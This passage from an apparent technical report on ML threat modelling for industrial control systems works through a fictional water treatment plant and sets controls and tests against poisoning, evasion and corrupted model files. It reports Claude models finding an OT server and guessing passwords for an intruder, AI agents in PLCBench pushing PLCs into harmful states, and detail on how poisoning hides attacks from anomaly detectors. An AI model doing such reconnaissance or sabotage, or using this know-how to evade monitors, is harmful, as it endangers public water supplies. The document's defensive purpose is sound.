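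According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, an unknown attacker entered the office network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico in January 2026. The attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of operational technology (OT) and left most of the technical work to Anthropic's Claude models, while OpenAI's models processed the stolen data. Within hours, Claude had found a server linking the office network to OT systems and identified it as important without specific instructions about OT. It then read the supplier's documentation, compiled likely passwords and tried them automatically.

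None of the passwords worked, and Dragos, an OT security company, found no sign that the attacker got into the OT network. The attacker used AI as a tool, so the case is not an attack on an ML component. Dragos concluded that AI reduces the OT knowledge an attacker needs but does not supply new techniques for attacking control systems. This conclusion is based on models available at the start of 2026, and the attacker never got far enough to test what those models could do with a PLC.

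In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents, built on five language models, network access to four commercial PLCs, each of which controlled one of four simulated processes. An agent received the PLC's address, a description of the process and a harmful goal. It had to work out how to communicate with the PLC and which of its variables affected the process. An attempt counted as a success only if independent records showed that the harmful state had lasted.

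Of 240 attempts, 75 (31.3%) succeeded, with at least one success for every combination of PLC and process. Ninety-eight attempts ended before the agent had read any valid data from the PLC. In another 62, the agent changed a variable that mattered but had no lasting effect. Among the attempts that got as far as changing such a variable, 64.0% succeeded when the agent saw more of the process, compared with 44.2% when it saw less. The tests used 118 hours of PLC time, or about half an hour per attempt.

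These results are most relevant to false commands, which the reactor team rated as requiring medium skill because attackers can use simulators to learn how a plant would respond. The agents had no simulator, but they could watch the process, and some succeeded without prior knowledge of the PLC's program. Medium now looks like an overestimate of the skill needed to attack a PLC that an intruder can already reach. The results are less relevant to false sensor data, which the team rated as requiring high skill, because the agents did not have to keep several readings consistent while an anomaly detector monitored them.

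Revising VDMA's scores to account for AI could raise its risk ratings. An attacker who sends fake sensor data over the network scored 14 points, including 6 for expert skill, 4 for a month's work and 4 for a moderate window of opportunity. If AI reduces the necessary skill to ordinary proficiency, worth 3 points, the total falls to 11, which raises the likelihood from medium to high. If AI also cuts the work to two weeks, the total falls to 9, the same as for VDMA's attacker with local access, and the risk also rises from medium to high.

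The score for opportunity should stay at 4 points, because Zhou and colleagues gave their agents network access at the start, and in Monterrey a login page kept the attacker out. Owners have good reason to lower their old scores for skill and time, but the score for opportunity should still depend on their own defences.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies give the most direct official advice on threat modelling. They tell owners to update threat models regularly with attacks specific to AI, such as adversarial inputs and data poisoning. They also recommend adding ATLAS when a team maps attackers' behaviour with ATT&CK.

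The agencies' example pairs ATLAS with the Enterprise matrix, even though the guidance is about OT. Analysts who followed it literally for the attack on the dairy's pump would lack the ICS entries for false process messages and damaged equipment. The pairing is only an example, so owners can use all three catalogues.

The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They are concerned about reliability, because a language model can give an operator a plausible but false answer. The wording applies most clearly to language models and leaves more room to use small predictive models. For AI in general, the agencies want owners to limit its active control of the plant without a person involved, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation.

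Where OT data have to reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer through a staging buffer that staff can audit. The buffer would be a sensible place to check an export for poisoned records before a supplier trains on them, for example by comparing it with a second sensor's log. One-way transfer suits a model used only for advice, since a person can act on it. An optimiser outside the plant would need a path back in to change setpoints, so the owner would have to run it inside the OT network or give up the one-way link.

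Some of the agencies' less prominent advice would also help against attacks on ML. They suggest training operators to check a model's output against other sensors or their own senses, which could expose a warmed sensor. They want suppliers to disclose AI embedded in their products, say where the models are hosted, and report signs that a model can give improper advice. They also want owners to be able to switch the AI features off and to have an incident response plan that explains how to bypass a model that fails or comes under attack.

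The guidance is weaker in its worked example. A fictional company considers a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. An attacker like the one Chebolu and colleagues studied would instead want the model to rate a worn generator as healthy. The company requires stored and transmitted data to be protected and any changes to be logged, which would help against crude poisoning. But none of its requirements would lead the analyst to ask who could benefit from a missed failure.

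In another example, staff monitor a maintenance model with an algorithm that looks for outliers in its predictions. The algorithm would catch a sudden absurd forecast, but it would be much less likely to catch forecasts that an attacker had shifted by a day or two each month.

The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards are mostly written for IT, but still point owners to three documents from ETSI, a European standards body. These cover general guidance, baseline security requirements and the security of the data supply chain. An owner could use the data supply chain document for the historian export, but would have to work out separately what a corrupted model could do to the process.

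### What may follow it

The NSA's AI Security Center helped write the joint guidance, so it already reflects the views of the main US signals intelligence agency. The German and Dutch cyber security agencies also co-authored it, but the European Union did not. EU rules may matter sooner for incident reporting than for threat modelling. Fein and colleagues list the NIS 2 Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act among the rules that could require a company to report the same incident more than once.

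The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners have also published principles for connecting OT securely. Ginter and colleagues welcome them for treating network segmentation, especially when hardware enforces it, as a main defence instead of a substitute for other defences. If hardware lets data flow only outwards, an intruder cannot reconfigure it to let commands in, which strengthens the case for one-way transfer.

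NIST's revision of its OT security guide, under way since January 2026, could do more for threat modelling than either. VDMA already takes its categories of threat events from the current edition, so an entry in the revision for falsified model inputs or training data would reach analysts who don't use ATLAS.

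## A worked threat model of a water treatment plant

The example below covers a whole plant, whereas the worked example in the joint guidance lists a single risk. The plant is fictional, and its numbers are illustrative.

The fictional plant treats river water for a small town. Filters remove particles, a pump adds chlorine, and the water spends 140 minutes in a tank while the chlorine disinfects it. The control equipment resembles that of SWaT, the Singapore testbed. According to *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017), SWaT has PLCs, a layered network, HMIs, a supervisory workstation and a historian. SWaT produces five gallons of drinking water a minute. The fictional plant is much larger but, like SWaT, records every signal once a second.

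The plant uses two models from the same supplier:

- The **anomaly detector** is an autoencoder that runs on a server beside the historian. Every month the supplier retrains it on the last 30 days of historian data, leaving out records that raised an alarm unless an operator dismissed the alarm as false.
- The **dosing adviser** recommends a chlorine dose once an hour. The supplier hosts it and serves several other waterworks from it. The plant sends its readings out, and the operator reads the advice on a separate screen and types in the new dose.

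### What each model can do

The plant relies on both models, although officially they only advise. When it installed the detector, it cancelled a nightly inspection of the pumps, so if the detector misses a fault, nobody checks the pumps until morning. The adviser makes 24 recommendations a day, and an operator who has accepted several hundred good ones will probably accept the next. The analyst therefore records what would happen if staff always did what the model suggested.

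The PLC limits the damage by accepting only doses between 1.0 and 3.0 milligrams per litre (mg/l) and changing the dose by at most 0.1 mg/l an hour. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for language models at wastewater plants, in which conventional controllers determine the final setpoints and limit how fast and how often those setpoints change. For more frequent use, the study recommends extra safeguards, including an independent layer that verifies safety.

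The plant also has some ordinary safeguards, most of them familiar from US water rules:

- A flow switch stops the dosing pump when no water is flowing. Design guidelines from the State of Connecticut recommend wiring one in series with the pump.
- Scales under the chlorine tank show how much chemical the pump has used. Illinois General Assembly's *Title 35* requires scales or a volumetric device for this purpose.
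- The tank that feeds the pump holds no more than 30 hours' supply, a limit from Idaho Administrative Code's *Idaho Admin. Code r. 58.01.08.531*. This limits how long an overdose can last, but not how strong it can be.
- A second chlorine analyser, with its own sample pipe, stops the plant's supply to the town if the outgoing water contains less than 0.2 mg/l. The federal rule in J. J. Keller's *Disinfection* lets plants choose between such a shut-off and backup dosing equipment.

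These safeguards don't involve ML, but they belong in the threat model because they determine which attacks on a model can cause physical harm.

### Adding the missing elements

A conventional drawing would show the instruments, PLCs, operator display and historian. The analyst adds the training store, the detector's model file, the path by which a new file reaches the plant, and the dosing service. The analyst also adds the water, because a false reading can start there.

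The elements fall into four zones. The process zone contains the water and instruments, and the control zone contains the PLCs and the operator display. The monitoring zone contains the historian and the detector. The fourth zone contains the supplier's systems, although they are in another company's building. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense advises analysts to mark the security boundary especially carefully where a supplier shares responsibility.

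The analyst then asks the same three questions about every element:

| Element | Zone | Evasion: could someone change what a model or its users see? | Poisoning: could someone change what a model learns? | Inversion: could someone infer secrets from a model here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water and instruments | Process | Yes, at an instrument or its sample pipe | Yes, because readings become training data | No |
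| PLCs and their network | Control | Yes, by altering readings on the way to the historian | Yes, in the same way | No, though an eavesdropper could collect raw data |
| Operator display | Control | Yes, by hiding an alarm | Yes, by dismissing genuine alarms as false | Only from the alarms it shows |
| Historian | Monitoring | Yes, because the detector reads from it | Yes, by changing stored records | No, a thief would take the records themselves |
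| Detector's model file | Monitoring | Yes, by raising the alarm threshold | Yes, by replacing the file | Yes, by copying and studying the file |
| Update path | Between supplier and monitoring | No | Yes, by delivering a different model | Yes, by copying the file in transit |
| Training store | Supplier | No | Yes, by changing records or labels | No, a thief would take the records themselves |
| Dosing service | Supplier | Yes, by altering the hourly readings | Yes, through any customer's data | Yes, by sending queries |

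The display is the least obvious entry under poisoning. When an operator dismisses an alarm, the records that triggered it go back into the training data, so anyone who can use the display can influence the next version of the detector.

### Eight threats

The answers lead to eight threats. The last column compares them with the threats that VDMA lists for its example plant:

| Threat | What the attacker must control | Physical consequence | In the conventional model? |
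|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed chlorine sample | The water reaching one analyser | Too little chlorine | Partly, as altered sensor readings |
| False readings to the detector | The link between the PLCs and the historian | A pump wears out unnoticed | Partly, as forged reporting messages |
| Slow drift during retraining | One level sensor, for weeks | A tank later runs empty and damages a pump | No |
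| Altered training records | The historian or the training store | The detector ignores a particular fault | No |
| Corrupted model file | The supplier's server or the update path | The detector stays silent when the attacker wants | Yes, as a compromised update server |
| Muted alarm | The operator display | Staff miss a real fault | Yes, but for the production management system |
| Biased dosing model | Data from another of the supplier's customers | Too little chlorine in unusual conditions, such as very cold water | No |
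| Inference from the dosing service | An ordinary customer account | None directly, but knowledge of the plant's operating limits could help plan another attack | No |

VDMA listed two of the eight, listed threats similar to two others and missed four. Its limit of three or four threats per asset may explain some of the gaps.

A threat may be listed in a threat model and still get no controls. VDMA considers an attacker who distributes malicious software through the update server, but it rates the server's impact as low on all three scales and the likelihood as low. Its matrix gives a low risk, for which VDMA requires no countermeasures. In the fictional plant, the update path delivers the detector. If the analyst raises the impact to medium for this reason, the risk becomes medium-low, and VDMA's reduced set of controls applies.

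The last threat has no direct physical consequence, but the analyst should keep it in the threat model. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that attackers can use centralised operating data to plan a more targeted physical effect, and a model trained on that data may reveal some of the same information.

### Tracing the disturbed sample to the tap

Suppose the river water uses up 1.0 mg/l of chlorine, so a dose of 2.0 mg/l leaves 1.0 mg/l, which is the adviser's target. Someone disturbs the sample so that the first analyser reads 0.6 mg/l too high. The adviser receives a reading of 1.6 mg/l and recommends a lower dose. Because the PLC allows only small changes, the reduction takes six hours. The dose is then 1.4 mg/l and the analyser reads 1.0 mg/l, exactly on target, but the water contains only 0.4 mg/l. Every step has stayed within the PLC's limits, and the shut-off at 0.2 mg/l has not tripped.

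Disinfection depends on the concentration of chlorine multiplied by the contact time in minutes. The US federal regulations, in eCFR's *Analytical and monitoring requirements*, list the product needed to inactivate 99.9% of *Giardia*, an intestinal parasite. At 10 °C and pH 7.5, it is 134 when the water contains 1.0 mg/l and 125 when it contains 0.4 mg/l. The plant normally achieves

1.0 × 140 = 140,

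which is just enough. During the attack it achieves

0.4 × 140 = 56,

less than half of what the table requires. The table is for plants that do not filter their water. This plant's filters also remove parasites, so the attack uses up much of the safety margin without necessarily making anyone ill.

The detector could flag the attack, because the river water now seems to use up only 0.4 mg/l of chlorine instead of 1.0. But river water also gets cleaner in dry weather, and a detector trained on data from such a period may not flag the new figure. The scales are a better check because they show that the pump is using 30% less chemical for the same flow, whatever the analyser reports. The operator also has to approve six reductions in a row, so a rule requiring a manual sample after three changes in the same direction could help.

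### A control and a test for each threat

Engineers should run the technical tests on copies of the models and recorded data, not on the live plant.

| Threat | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed chlorine sample | A locked cabinet, comparison of the scales with the flow, and the hand-sample rule | In a drill, raise the recorded chlorine readings by 0.6 mg/l and see whether operators follow the advice |
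| False readings to the detector | A separate cable that carries a few signals straight to the detector | Replay an old day on every signal except those few and check for an alarm |
| Slow drift during retraining | A fixed copy of the first detector, and a person who reads the tank gauge each shift | Retrain a copy on drifting data and compare both detectors on recorded faults |
| Altered training records | A second log of key signals that historian users cannot change | Change one day in a test export and see whether a comparison finds it |
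| Corrupted model file | Signed files, approval by a second person and a saved earlier version | Submit an unsigned file, then a signed but deliberately weakened model |
| Muted alarm | A warning lamp that does not depend on the display | Trigger a test alarm every shift |
| Biased dosing model | The PLC's limits and a simple formula as a second opinion | Compare the advice with the formula on recorded cold days |
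| Inference from the dosing service | Limits on queries, and advice rounded to 0.1 mg/l | Have the supplier run a membership inference test before each release |

In that test, the signature check should stop the first model file, and the check against recorded faults should stop the second. The second file matters most because a compromised supplier can correctly sign a corrupted model.

A second sensor helps against an attack only if the attacker cannot compromise it in the same way as the first. Kravchik and colleagues argue that redundant sensors protect against faults but not against targeted attacks, since they usually share a location, physical protection and a supplier. The scales are useful here because they measure weight instead of chlorine and are in a different part of the plant.

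The test of false readings should also include some that are physically consistent. In the *ConAML* (2020) experiment on SWaT data, altered flow readings got past an ML anomaly detector while staying within the limits of the process. The anomalies were normal readings with random noise added, so the result does not show that the method would hide a real attack, but it is a good reason not to rely on a replayed day alone.

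Adding related signals may make drift harder to hide. In Kravchik and Shabtai's 2020 experiments, two extra sensors prevented poisoning from hiding three SWaT attacks. But in their 2021 experiments, the same three attacks succeeded in at least some settings against models that combined three or four signals. Gradual attacks were the easiest to prepare in those experiments. In one, the reported tank level rose by 1 mm a second until the real tank risked running empty. With the default alarm threshold, one or two poisoned stretches of data were enough to hide the attack.

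An easier precaution is to run a second detector based on principal component analysis (PCA), which stayed fairly stable in the contamination experiment. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, PCA took 1.5 seconds to train, while the autoencoder took 117 seconds on more powerful hardware. PCA missed more attacks than the autoencoder when the training data were clean, so it should supplement the autoencoder, not replace it. If their results begin to differ after retraining, engineers should examine the new data before installing the retrained model.

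Good records make these controls more useful. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging a model's decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. At this plant the operator types in every dose, so an ordinary log would attribute every dose change to the operator. The log should also record which changes followed the adviser's recommendation.

### Thirty-six hours of false data

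How much false data would the slow drift require? At one record a second, a 30-day retraining window contains

60 × 60 × 24 × 30 = 2,592,000 records.

Suppose an attacker can falsify 5% of the records, which is within the 1% to 10% range of the contamination experiment. That is 129,600 records, or 36 hours of false data. If the attacker instead added 129,600 false records to a complete export, the false share would be slightly lower, at 129,600 / 2,721,600 ≈ 4.8%.

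Five per cent is not a threshold for success, since some detectors in the experiment failed at 1% and others barely changed at 10%.

Whether the plant would notice 36 hours of false data depends on the signal:

- **Chlorine.** Unless the state approves another procedure, eCFR requires staff to calibrate continuous chlorine analysers against a hand sample at least every five days, or 120 hours. If 36 continuous hours of false data start at a random moment, the chance that they include a calibration is 36/120, or 30%. Even then, the technician may assume that the instrument has drifted, correct it and move on.
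- **Turbidity**, or cloudiness. Filtered water needs a measurement every four hours, so 36 hours would include nine. But a plant may use a continuous instrument instead, if it checks the instrument regularly, and then nine independent samples become one stream of readings that an attacker could falsify.
- **Tank level.** These monitoring rules do not cover it. Discovery depends on someone reading the gauge on the tank, or on the tank overflowing.

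An attacker would therefore probably prefer the level sensor.

The 36 hours need not be continuous. Spread over 30 nights, they come to 72 minutes a night. A technician who always samples the chlorine at ten in the morning would never catch this. If the technician instead chose a random time of day for each of the month's six samples, each would have a 5% chance of falling within those 72 minutes. The chance that at least one did would be

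1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

Varying the sampling time costs almost nothing, though a one-in-four chance is still poor protection.

A longer retraining window makes the attack harder. With 90 days of data, 5% is 388,800 records, or 108 hours. A continuous attack of that length would have a 90% chance of including a chlorine calibration, and with a window of 100 days or more it would always include one. If the attacker instead works 72 minutes a night, the chance that at least one random sample exposes the false readings rises from 26% to about 60%, because the technician takes 18 samples instead of six.

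But with the longer window, false records would stay in the data for three monthly retrainings instead of one. The detector would also adapt more slowly to real changes, such as spring meltwater, and might raise more false alarms. The longer window does little to protect the tank level unless someone checks the gauge.

Separate validation data can keep the poisoned model from reaching the plant, although they do not change the 36 hours. If the supplier instead validates on a random tenth of the same export, about 12,960 of those 259,200 records are false and could lead an engineer to loosen the threshold.

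The plant therefore needs validation data from another source. It could keep recordings of staged faults from when it installed the detector, on a drive that neither the historian's users nor the supplier can change. The recordings should include at least one fault for each physical consequence in the threat table that the detector is supposed to catch. Every new model would have to detect all the faults that its predecessor detected.

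An engineer with clean recordings of this kind would probably have noticed the worst failures in the contamination experiment before installing the model, but would probably have missed a narrow attack on a condition missing from the recordings.

Old recordings also become less representative as the plant changes. Engineers could add the hour of data around each hand sample, when someone has confirmed that the chlorine reading was right. That would add about six hours of trustworthy data a month, but only for chlorine.

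### What the exercise cannot settle

The exercise shows how each attack could work in this plant, but not how likely it is. VDMA's scoring method can rate likelihood, but the result depends on the analyst's assumptions. For example, one analyst might assume that making a level sensor's readings drift slowly requires a month of work (4 points), expert skill (6), restricted knowledge of the plant (3), a moderate window of opportunity (4) and standard equipment (0). The total is 17 points, which VDMA converts to a medium likelihood. Another analyst might assume that the detector is a common product that anyone can study (0) and that an attacker with AI tools needs only ordinary proficiency (3). The total is then 11, a high likelihood.

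Both analysts could defend their numbers, and no record of such attacks exists to show whose are more accurate. The points also measure only how hard an attack would be, not whether anyone wants to harm this town.

The three questions are also limited to the kinds of attack they cover. For example, someone could make the second chlorine analyser read too low. The shut-off would then work as designed and cut the town's water supply, including the water for fighting fires. None of the questions leads to this threat, because no model is involved. The federal rule accounts for part of the danger by letting a state reject automatic shut-off where it would interfere with fire protection.

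An analyst could find this threat with STPA-Sec, because cutting off the water is an unsafe control action here. A red team with incomplete knowledge of the plant might find others, as one did in the drone wargame. Both methods can add threats to the list, but neither can show that the list is complete. If a review finds nothing new, the list may be complete, or the reviewers may have asked the same questions as the people before them.
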